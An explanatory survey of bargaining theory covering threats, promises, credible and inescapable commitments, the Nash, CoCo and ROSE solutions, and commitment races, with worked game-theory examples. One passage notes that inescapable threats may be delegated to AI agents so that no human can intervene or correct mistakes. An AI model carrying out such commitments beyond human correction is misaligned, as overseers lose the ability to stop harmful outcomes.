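# Threats and commitment in bargaining between agents that model each other

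## Threats, commitments and two kinds of dependence

Bargaining takes place when two parties could both gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a house or a union and an employer negotiate a wage. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes it as a situation in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. The difficulty is in choosing one. If a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to the seller, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but those two values alone don't determine the price.

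The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal. An outside option is what one side can get by leaving the negotiation altogether. The two are often the same, but they can differ. For example, workers on strike live on strike pay while the dispute lasts (their disagreement payoff), but they could also quit and take jobs elsewhere (their outside option).

One side applies pressure by trying to make disagreement worse for the other. Its effect depends a good deal on how well each side knows what the other stands to lose and how the other will react.

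### Threats, warnings and promises

A threat is an announcement by one agent, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target complies, where carrying out the threat would also harm the threatener. This last condition matters most. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a driver who threatens to bump any car that does not give way. He wants the other driver to believe the threat and never test it. He has no reason to cause a collision beforehand, and none once the other car has gone through, because a crash would then only damage both cars.

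In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested keeping the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to do what he says anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, that is a threat. A true warning helps both sides because it prevents an outcome neither wants, and the speaker only has to convey the truth. Making a threat is harder because the speaker has to explain why he would do something he would plainly rather not do. The definition of a threat doesn't require the harm to fall more heavily on the target than on the threatener. Schelling pointed out that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the owner of the old car believes it.

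A promise is an announcement that one will benefit the other side if it complies. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a university lecture on deterrence, notes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, because he then has to carry it out, while a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because he then has to provide the benefit. The other side therefore has reason to doubt both. In practice, threats and promises are usually made together, because a target who gives in wants some assurance that the harm will then stop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, illustrates this with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The extortion works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. Schelling found the line between threat and promise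 so hard to draw that he ended up treating them as two aspects of one tactic, fixing in advance how one will respond to whatever the other side does.

### Credible and inescapable commitments

A commitment is a step taken in advance that removes some of one's own later options or makes them worse for oneself. Schelling's example of the house buyer shows why someone might want fewer options. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 but hopes to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, since the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would walk away, and he can show the seller why.

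The bet makes the buyer's commitment credible, meaning that the seller believes it because the buyer would carry it out if the occasion arose. The seller can still undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and adding that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

A driver who approaches a junction too fast to stop cannot give way, even if someone offers to pay him. His commitment is inescapable, meaning that he cannot withdraw it even if both sides would later prefer that.

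A commitment can also be inescapable without being credible. Slantchev gives the example of the doomsday device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off automatically after any atomic explosion on Soviet territory. The device is useless as a deterrent because the Soviets have neglected to tell the Americans about it, and the Americans cannot believe in a device they have never heard of.

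Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, an online chapter for economics students, requires a commitment to be both observable and irreversible, and says a reversible one leaves the game unchanged. Requiring observability seems right, but requiring irreversibility looks too strong, because what matters is how hard a commitment is to undo. The buyer can reverse his bet at a price, but it still helps him if the third party lives far away or drives a hard bargain.

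The distinction matters when a threat fails. Once the target has refused, the harm no longer serves any purpose, and Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, although they may disagree about how. They may find a way if the commitment is credible but escapable, but if it is inescapable, the harm follows. Inescapable commitments are still attractive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI agents and leaves nobody able to correct a mistake.

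### Dependence of interests and dependence of choices

Two agents can depend on each other in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is dependence of interests, the extent to which one agent's payoff depends on what the other does. The sociologist Emerson built a theory of power on it in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In his theory, A's dependence on B increases with how much A wants something B controls and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. For example, a lender has more power over a home builder who needs a loan if the builder badly wants the house and has few other lenders to turn to. Those other lenders are the builder's outside option. Emerson concluded that it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom.

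Dependence of choices is how far one agent's decision varies with the other's decision, or with a prediction of it. Often one agent simply reacts to the other, as when a shop cuts its prices after seeing a rival do so. But dependence can also hold between agents who never observe each other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call the general relation "subjunctive dependence". For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone who reads one display can infer the other, although neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first were green. A good prediction of an agent's decision is like the second calculator's answer, because it varies with the decision even though it is made first.

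Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns the agent an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. But the twins will make the same choice, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and they do far better if both cooperate.

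Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do with this knowledge. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, she should defect. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a rival theory under which she should cooperate, but they admit that it still lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed procedure giving a different answer from the one it actually gives. Good predictions vary with the decisions they predict, so this kind of dependence exists whichever theory is right about how to act.

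Both kinds of dependence appear in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers him a lift to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. His interests depend heavily on her, since being left behind would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. Her interests depend on him for only $1,000, but her choice depends on his, because she will drive him only if she predicts that he will pay. If he would see no point in paying once he was safe, he cannot honestly say that he would pay, so she leaves him there. He may know exactly what each of them stands to gain and still die because he overlooked how her decision depends on his.

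The same gap can ruin a threat. Suppose a gang locks a hospital's files, correctly works out that the outage will cost the hospital $2 million, and demands $200,000. The gang understands the hospital's interests, but the board decided years ago never to pay a ransom, whatever the loss, so the hospital's decision does not depend on what the gang does. The hospital loses its files and the gang has wasted its effort. Another gang might make the reverse mistake, correctly predicting from past cases that a hospital will pay without knowing that it would have paid ten times as much.

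Knowing what an agent wants is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists preferences as one cause of behaviour, alongside private information and beliefs, including beliefs about what the other side believes. It adds that an agent's strategy is unobservable and that agents may have reasons to misrepresent it.

### Two small games

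Chicken is the standard model of a contest of nerve. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can hold firm or yield. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **A yields** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A driver who holds firm gets 5 if the other yields and −100 if the other also holds firm, a difference of 105 points. If the driver yields, the other's choice changes the driver's payoff by one point.

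In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two obvious ones, in which one driver holds firm and the other yields. In a third, each driver holds firm with probability 5/104, just under 5%, and expects a payoff of about −0.05. The payoffs don't determine which of the three to expect, which makes commitment attractive. If A visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, B must choose between crashing for −100 and yielding for −1, so B yields and A gets 5. Slantchev solves a game of the same shape with a milder crash, −5 for each side. Without commitment, each side escalates a fifth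 of the time and expects −0.2, but a side that can first destroy its own means of backing down gets 1. A driver who keeps the wheel can instead stake something on holding firm, such as money or reputation, but in the first game the stake must be worth more than 99 points. With less at stake, he would still rather yield than crash, and the other driver would know it.

Backward induction is the usual method for solving games in which players take turns. One starts at the last move, works out what that player would choose, takes that choice as given, and goes back to the move before it. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money is better off accepting any positive offer. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible.

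Now suppose the responder announces beforehand that she will reject anything under $4. This is a threat in the strict sense, since rejecting $3 would cost her $3. If she decides afresh when the offer arrives, she will take the $3, so the proposer can ignore the announcement. Yet it is a Nash equilibrium for the proposer to offer $4 and the responder to follow her rule. He cannot gain by offering less, and her rule costs her nothing as long as he offers $4. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because it depends on a threat she would not carry out. Collins gives an everyday example in which a customer threatens to complain about poor service. Complaining would leave her with −1 and keeping quiet with 1, so she would keep quiet. The company earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good, so it serves her badly whether she threatens or not.

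All of this assumes an agent that decides afresh at every step. A commitment fixes a decision in advance, and the kind of commitment an agent needs depends on the order of play. A driver in Chicken can commit to a single action, holding firm. The responder moves second, so she has to commit to a reaction that depends on the offer. Schelling used this difference to distinguish an ordinary commitment from a threat.

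The Nash bargaining solution answers a different question, namely which agreement two parties should reach if they settle by general principles instead of manoeuvre. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates its ingredients compactly: a set of payoff pairs that the two sides could agree on, and the pair they get without agreement. Nash required that the solution leave no joint gain unused, treat players in identical positions alike, stay the same when someone rescales a player's utility, and stay the same when options that nobody chose drop out. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the agreement that maximises

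(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two sides' payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. For $10 and two sides who value money equally and get nothing without a deal, the rule gives $5 each. If one side would get $2 without a deal, it receives $6 and the other $4. In Chicken, two drivers with the same disagreement payoff would toss a coin for who yields, which is worth 2 to each on average. Since the disagreement point enters the formula directly, anyone who can credibly worsen the other side's position without a deal has a way to shift the deal itself.

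Evidence on how well threats work between agents that model each other comes from several sources. Formal theory derives results from assumed payoffs and beliefs, so its results are only as good as those assumptions. Simulations with software agents let researchers vary what each agent knows about the other, but only in environments the researchers built. Bargaining experiments with people and records of threats between states involve real decisions, although the records seldom show what each side believed. The newest evidence comes from experiments with language models, which can bargain in ordinary language and whose instructions researchers can change at will.

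## Theory: what a threat is worth when both sides know the stakes

### How likely punishment has to be

Blackmail and deterrence both use threats to influence someone's choice. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats both as coercion and describes them with one small game. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. A target that knows all the payoffs still has to judge how likely the threatener is to punish.

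Suppose the target gets R if it resists and escapes punishment, C if it complies, and P if it resists and the threatener punishes it. If the target thinks that resistance will bring punishment with probability p, then resisting is worth (1 − p) × R + p × P on average, while complying is worth C. The target does better to comply if

p > (R − C) / (R − P).

The fraction on the right, the critical risk, is what the target loses by complying divided by what it loses if the threatener punishes it. If the target gets 100 for resisting unpunished, 60 for complying and 0 if punished, the critical risk is 40/100, or 0.4.

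A threatener that the target doesn't fully believe can still succeed by asking for less or by threatening something worse. If complying leaves the target with 90 instead of 60, the critical risk falls to 0.1. It also falls to 0.1 if the demand is unchanged but punishment would leave the target with −300. In either case, the target should give in even if it is nearly 90% sure that the threatener is bluffing.

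The calculation assumes that the threatener will not punish a target that complies. Suppose the target thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the threatener will punish it anyway, leaving it with 0. Complying is then worth only 45, and the critical risk rises to 0.55. A threatener with a reputation for breaking its word therefore needs a more believable threat to get the same concession.

A threat works only if the target thinks it is likely enough to be carried out, so the threatener has to create that belief. Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener. If both sides know the payoffs and nothing holds the threatener to its word, the target assigns zero probability to the threat being carried out, and the threat fails.

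Ellsberg listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the target unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational (or actually be irrational, like Hitler). The driver who throws away his steering wheel uses the first, and Schelling's house buyer, with his $5,000 bet, uses the second. The last two require some doubt about the threatener's payoffs or reasoning. If both sides know the stakes and reason well, only binding and forfeits are left.

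### Nash's model of binding threats

In Ellsberg's game the demand is fixed and only one side makes threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) models bargaining in which both sides can make threats and the terms are still open. Each side first binds itself to a threat, which it will carry out if they reach no deal. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. The sides then divide the gains over that point according to the Nash bargaining solution, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the eventual deal.

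The result is simplest if payoffs are transferable, meaning that the sides can pay each other and a dollar is worth the same to both. Let V be the most they can get in total by cooperating, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement payoffs. A deal then adds V − d₁ − d₂ to what they would have without one, and the Nash solution gives each side half of this. Side 1 ends up with

d₁ + (V − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (V + d₁ − d₂)/2,

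and side 2 with (V + d₂ − d₁)/2.

Suppose V is 100 and each side would get 10 without a deal. With a deal, they get 50 each. Now suppose side 1 commits to a threat that, if carried out, would leave it with 0 and side 2 with −40. Side 1 then gets (100 + 0 + 40)/2 = 70 from the deal, and side 2 gets 30. Side 1 gains 20 without having to carry out the threat.

Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ affects the split. Harm to either side makes that side more eager to settle, so equal harms cancel. A threat that would leave both sides with −40 is therefore useless, since they would still get 50 each. One that would leave the threatener with −60 and the target with −40 would reduce the threatener's share to 40.

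This seems to contradict Schelling's point that someone might successfully threaten to smash an old car with a new one. But Schelling's driver commits to a complete response, including what the other driver must do to avoid a crash, whereas a side in Nash's model commits only to the harm that will follow if talks fail and leaves the terms of agreement open.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on how threats work, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob's critical risk is only 0.1. If Alice binds herself to press the button unless they reach a deal, Nash's formula gives her half the difference between the two harms, or $4,750. If she can also bind herself to a particular demand, she can ask for almost the whole $10,000, since Bob would rather keep a few dollars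 than none.

When both sides can make threats, each tries to shift the difference d₁ − d₂ in its own favour. Choosing threats is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, although the bargain as a whole is not. The game has a minmax value, which is the best difference that side 1 can guarantee whatever side 2 does. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which this value reveals an advantage that is easy to miss. Side 1 chooses the row and side 2 chooses the column.

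| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The same payoffs are open to both players, and neither can guarantee itself more than 0. But if player 1 chooses the top row, it gets 1 more than player 2 in either column. Player 2 can then decide only whether they both do well or both do badly. The most they can get in total is 3, so Nash's solution keeps the difference of 1 and gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2.

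### Why the threats have to be binding

Harsanyi and Selten used the term "variable threats" only for situations where each side can choose how it would retaliate and can commit itself to doing so, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) recount in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. Otherwise the threats are fixed, and the situation determines what each side gets without a deal.

In the example with 100 to share, if talks fail, side 1 can carry out its threat and get 0, or drop it and get 10, so it would drop it. Side 2 can work this out from the payoffs, so they bargain from (10, 10) and get 50 each. Side 1 therefore gains nothing from the threat, whereas it would gain 20 if it could bind itself to carry it out.

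In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extended Nash's reasoning to two players who face each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's one-off game. Repetition generally helps because a side that fails to punish now can suffer for it later.

Even if a threatener can commit to its threat, each extra dollar the threat would cost to carry out lowers its value by 50 cents. Kohlberg and Neyman used this result to study officials who can hold up other people's business. They extended Nash's solution to any number of players by averaging over all the groups that might oppose one another. In their example, everyone, including a regulator, gets 1 if the regulator approves and 0 if it refuses. With one producer, the regulator has no leverage because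 refusal would hurt it as much as the producer. With three producers, it gets 1.5 and each producer gets 5/6. As the number of producers grows, the regulator's share approaches a quarter of all output.

If production requires approval from two regulators, their positions are together worth 42% of output. If approval from either one is enough, they are worth only 8.5%, because a producer can get round one by going to the other. An expected penalty for refusing without good reason also reduces the value of a regulator's position. If the penalty is a fraction c of the output lost, the value is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty of half the lost output cuts a single regulator's share from 25% to about 6%, even if the regulator never refuses anyone.

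Nash's formula also assumes that the two sides share the gains from a deal equally, however unequal they would be in a fight. Esteban and Sákovics (2008) reject this in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*. They imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of €10. In a legal dispute the lawyers would take €7, the sibling with the better lawyer would get €2 and the other €1. Nash's solution adds €3.50 to each, giving €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings should first agree to secure the €2 and €1, then consider what would happen if they fought over the remaining €7. The stronger sibling would again expect twice as much as the weaker one, so they secure those amounts too, and so on until nothing is left to dispute. The stronger sibling ends up with €6.67 and the weaker with €3.33.

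This result depends on the ratio between the disagreement payoffs, whereas Nash's formula depends only on their difference. A side that can shift the outcome of a fight slightly in its own favour might therefore gain much more than Nash's formula implies. Neither rule follows from the payoffs alone, so any estimate of a threat's value depends partly on how the two sides divide what is left.

### Threatening to leave

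A negotiator who threatens to walk out is relying on an outside option. A model of the bargaining process gives a different answer from Nash's formula with the value of that option as the disagreement payoff.

In alternating-offers bargaining, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round of delay. Suppose it shrinks by a tenth each round. The proposer must offer the other side what it could get by refusing and making its own proposal in the next round. If the proposer's share is x, the responder could get 0.9x by waiting, so x = 1 − 0.9x, which makes x about 0.53. As the loss from each round of delay shrinks, the first proposer's advantage disappears, and two equally patient sides split the sum almost 50–50.

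Now suppose that one side can respond to an offer by leaving for good and taking 30 elsewhere. The outcome doesn't change, because that side can get about 50 by staying and the other side knows it won't leave for 30. If the option is worth 60, that side will leave unless it gets at least 60, so the other side offers exactly 60 and keeps 40 rather than ending up with nothing. This is the outside option principle: an outside option matters only if it is better than what its owner would get anyway, and then the other side matches it. Experimenters have since tested the principle on people.

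The table compares the two approaches for a side that has something to fall back on, when there is 100 to share and the other side would get nothing without a deal.

| Value of the fallback | Its owner's share if it is a disagreement payoff | Its owner's share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Which column applies depends on when the payoff arrives. Every increase in strike pay makes waiting easier and so strengthens the workers' position. A job elsewhere, which pays only if they leave, raises their wage only if it is better than the deal they would otherwise get. The same distinction applies when one side attacks the other's fallback. An employer gains by cutting off the workers' strike pay, but not by persuading a rival firm to withdraw a job offer that nobody would have accepted.

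The *core*, a standard concept in cooperative game theory, is less specific. In the lecture slides *Cooperative Games*, Manea (2016) applies it to two players with outside options who are splitting a dollar. The core includes any split that gives each player at least the value of their outside option. In the core, outside options therefore set minimum shares but don't determine how to divide the rest.

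In Schelling's terms, a side that says it will leave for an alternative worth 60 if it is offered less is giving a warning, because it would want to leave anyway. A side that could get 50 by staying but says it will leave for an alternative worth 30 is making a threat. The other side can ignore that threat unless something binds the speaker to leave.

### The CoCo value

An arbitrator who wants to divide gains fairly while taking account of each side's strength can also use Nash's solution. Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, a companion to their longer paper. Each vendor can go to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or the beach, where there are 200. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1.

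| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $400 in total. They could make $680 in total if vendor 1 went alone.

Kalai and Kalai split every such game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same outcome. The best average here is $340. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The minmax value of this part is $100 for vendor 1 and −$100 for vendor 2. Adding the values of the two parts gives the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which is $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. The vendors reach it when vendor 1 works at the beach,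 vendor 2 works at the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

Nash's formula gives the same figures. Kalai and Kalai show that all the major solutions of this kind agree when the players can make side payments. They also show that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions, including that the players leave no money unclaimed and that an extra option never lowers the value of the player who gets it. They note that the players must be able to make binding agreements and side payments, and must care only about average winnings, not risk.

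If talks failed, the vendors would do the same thing whether or not they meant to put pressure on each other. In other games, the competitive part requires acts that neither player would otherwise choose. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, each driver's best threat is to hold firm, so the disagreement point is a crash in which each loses 100. The CoCo value gives each driver 2. This division is reasonable, but it assumes that both would crash if they failed to agree.

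In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that the CoCo value encourages people to invent ways of hurting each other. Suppose one player acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid being harmed by it. The CoCo value lets the first player collect up to $500 for not using it. If everyone adopted the rule, everyone would have a reason to build such weapons, even if the arbitrator meant to keep the peace.

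Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that an extra option never hurts its owner. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well at Chicken, but if he had one, others would expect him to swerve sometimes, which could leave him worse off. Similarly, it may make sense to pay someone who cannot avoid doing harm, but that doesn't justify paying someone who could refrain.

Diffractor suggests starting from a fallback that each side would want to follow if the other did. This could be a Nash equilibrium or, better, a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared signal and neither gains by departing from it, as with drivers at a traffic light. The sides then split any further gains equally. But there are usually many such equilibria, and the choice between them can determine the whole outcome. In Chicken, the two equilibria in which one driver holds firm and the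 other yields already give the highest possible total payoff of 4, so there is nothing left to split.

In a comment on Diffractor's post, a reader defends the harsher disagreement point, arguing that agents that choose a policy in advance may do best with one that includes crashing if talks fail, because they then rarely have to crash. On this view, the threat is no more artificial than any other commitment. The dispute is about whether the other side would give in, and the payoffs alone don't determine that.

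### The ROSE value

A later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), measures each side's strength by what it would gain from acting in its own interest. In the simplest case, only one side can act and the other can only pay. Suppose a factory owner upstream of a fishery earns 40 if she runs her plant dirty and 30 if she runs it clean, while the fishery gets 10 if the plant is dirty and 70 if it is clean. Without a payment, she would run it dirty. Under the ROSE value, the fishery pays her 10, plus a token amount, to run it clean, which leaves her with just over 40 and the fishery with just under 60.

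The CoCo value gives her 65 and the fishery 35, because she can threaten to keep polluting. If she could also poison the river, leaving herself with 0 and the fishery with −100, her CoCo value would rise to 100 and the fishery's would fall to 0, even though she doesn't want to poison it. Her ROSE value would still be 40. Likewise, the ROSE value gives Alice nothing for leaving her $500 button alone, while the CoCo value gives her $4,750.

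When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages two imaginary games, one in which side 1 moves first and one in which side 2 does. The first mover chooses an action and then pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for both together. Let S₁ be the most that side 1 can keep for itself in this way when it moves first, and S₂ the most that side 2 can keep when it does. In each game the second mover gets whatever remains of V. Side 1's average is therefore

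(V + S₁ − S₂)/2.

This is Nash's formula with S₁ and S₂ in place of the disagreement payoffs. A weapon that only destroys some of the other side's payoff doesn't raise S₁, because using it would reduce the total by as much as it reduces what side 1 has to give the other side for cooperating.

However, this protection has a serious gap, because it works only against harm that falls on the target whatever the target does. If the threatener can arrange for harm to fall only if the target refuses, the target could get less by refusing, but the two could still get as much together, so S₁ goes up. Ransomware that deletes a victim's files unless the victim pays is an example. The ROSE value therefore removes the reward for having a weapon, but not the reward for setting it to go off unless the other side gives in, which is the case that matters most for threats. The ROSE value does limit the damage,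 because the threatener's reward depends on what it gains from compliance and not on how much the target would suffer. Some conditional threats are also worth respecting, such as a householder's threat to fight off a burglar.

A second objection to the ROSE value concerns honest trade. A baker has already made a loaf and can hand it to a customer or throw it away. If the loaf is worth $5 to the customer, the CoCo value gives the baker $2.50. The ROSE value gives him about a cent, because he gives up nothing by handing over a loaf he would otherwise throw away. Defenders reply that he should negotiate before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, the customer must then promise him at least $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, and she pays only when she does, she must promise at least $2.02. Either way, he covers his costs on average but makes almost no profit.

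Both rules fail, in opposite directions, because neither considers what each side was entitled to before they met. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since in both cases a payment leaves both sides better off than no deal. The baker who withholds bread and the extortionist who threatens to burn it can face identical payoffs. They differ in who made the bread and who has a right to it, and an arbitrator needs a view on this to pay the baker and not the extortionist.

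It is also unclear why a self-interested agent would follow the ROSE value. When only one side can act, the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five fairly natural conditions. One of them is that an agent's ability to hurt the other side at no loss to itself should not affect the outcome. An agent that can commit to a threat has no reason to accept this condition unless it expects the target to refuse.

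### What known payoffs leave out

Nash assumed in 1950 that the two sides are equally skilled at bargaining and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". In his later model, this knowledge lets each side calculate what the other will accept, so they always reach a deal and neither carries out a threat.

A threatener that is unsure what the target stands to lose may have to carry out its threat. Suppose it can bind itself to punish a refusal, and that punishing would make it lose 20 and the target lose either 100 or 30, with equal probability. A demand for just under 30 always succeeds. A demand for just under 100 succeeds half the time and otherwise makes the threatener lose 20, so it is worth about 40 on average. A rational threatener therefore makes the larger demand and carries out its threat half the time. If it knew the target's loss, it would adjust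 the demand and never have to punish. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, describes the same dilemma for states, which want large concessions without a war but make war more likely by demanding more.

*The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) analyzes deterrence games in which players judge gains and losses as people tend to in psychological experiments, and each may be unsure about the other. A very small change in how much a challenger values the status quo can change whether it makes a threat at all. An outsider who estimates the payoffs slightly wrong may therefore predict the wrong choice.

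The models also treat each threat as private, between two sides that will never deal with anyone else. Bob might reasonably pay Alice $1,000 if nobody else had a button. If others are watching, paying her could cost him far more than $1,000, because the next threatener would learn that he gives in. Every result that depends on binding also requires the binding to hold, but real commitments sometimes fail.

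## Theory: commitments that may fail or be withdrawn

### How to bind oneself

In Schelling's house sale, each side knows that the other would rather concede than lose the deal. Schelling concluded that talks end when one side concedes because it thinks the other won't. A side that visibly cannot concede therefore has an advantage, which is why he wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". He compared this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which covers accidents that one party could still have prevented when the other no longer could. Similarly, a side that commits itself in bargaining leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a breakdown.

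One way to commit is to send a delegate. A board of directors might authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house and then not meet again for several months. The agent cannot pay more, so a seller who knows this gains nothing by arguing. A delegate can also have incentives of its own. A motorist's threat to sue over a minor collision may not seem serious, but an insurance company has to think about its reputation in later cases, so its threat is more believable.

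A public pledge works by making retreat embarrassing. Schelling described union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. They tell their members that the company can afford $2, and even that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. Accepting a low offer would then put their jobs at risk, and the company can see this. The tactic works only if both the demand and the settlement are public, so an employer might insist on secret talks. Pledges are also easier to defend if they rest on a principle. A wage demand of $2.07½, for example, is hard to present as final unless it comes from a cost-of-living formula.

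The third method is a contract with an outsider, such as the house buyer's bet. The seller could pay the outsider to cancel it, so Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be too expensive. He also imagined firms that specialize in such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

The other side can try to undo any of these commitments. If a union pledges to accept nothing less than a "productivity" raise, the employer can argue that the word has several meanings and that its offer satisfies one of them. This gives the union leaders an excuse to settle, but it also weakens their commitment, because the employer knows they have that excuse.

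Targets can use commitments too. Schelling mentioned police officers who write a car's license number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before they speak to the driver. The driver then has no reason to threaten them, because they can no longer tear up the ticket. A target that makes itself unreachable may prevent a threat if it does so before the threatener commits. If it does so afterwards, it only ensures that both sides suffer.

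### Why both sides may commit and collide

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know what the house is worth to each other, whoever first names a price and says the words gets that price. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. They then lose a sale that both wanted. (The next section discusses such commitment races.)

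*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this problem formally. As Dutta (2011) describes the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, the two sides announce their demands at the same time, before either knows how costly it will be to back down. If the demands add up to more than the total available, each side privately learns its own cost and chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. The cost is either zero or so high that the side would rather have no deal than back down.

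Let q be the probability that a side's cost of backing down is high enough to leave it stuck with its demand, and suppose that one side demands half the pie. The other side could ask for half too, or for nearly everything. If it turns out to be able to back down, asking for more does no harm, because it can still accept half. If it turns out to be stuck, it gains almost half the pie when the first side can back down, and loses half when the first side is also stuck. The larger demand therefore gives it a larger share on average if q is below one half. Dutta shows that every equilibrium then involves some risk of disagreement. Each side makes an aggressive demand in the hope that it will be stuck and the other won't.

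Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, assume instead that an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability q, whatever the two sides demand. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie worth 1, and each can either stay flexible or try to commit to demanding all of it. If only one side's commitment holds, that side gets everything. If neither holds, they split the pie equally, and if both hold, neither side gets anything.

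Against an opponent who attempts to commit, a side that does the same gets the whole pie with probability q(1 − q) and half of it with probability (1 − q)². On average it gets

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 = (1 − q²)/2.

If a side stays flexible while its opponent attempts commitment, it gets half the pie when the attempt fails and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is (1 − q)/2, where q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. For any q between 0 and 1, this is less than it would get by also attempting commitment. Against a flexible opponent, a side averages (1 + q)/2 if it attempts commitment and gets 1/2 if it stays flexible. The table shows a side's average payoff when q is 0.5.

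| | Opponent attempts | Opponent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt to commit** | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| **Stay flexible** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

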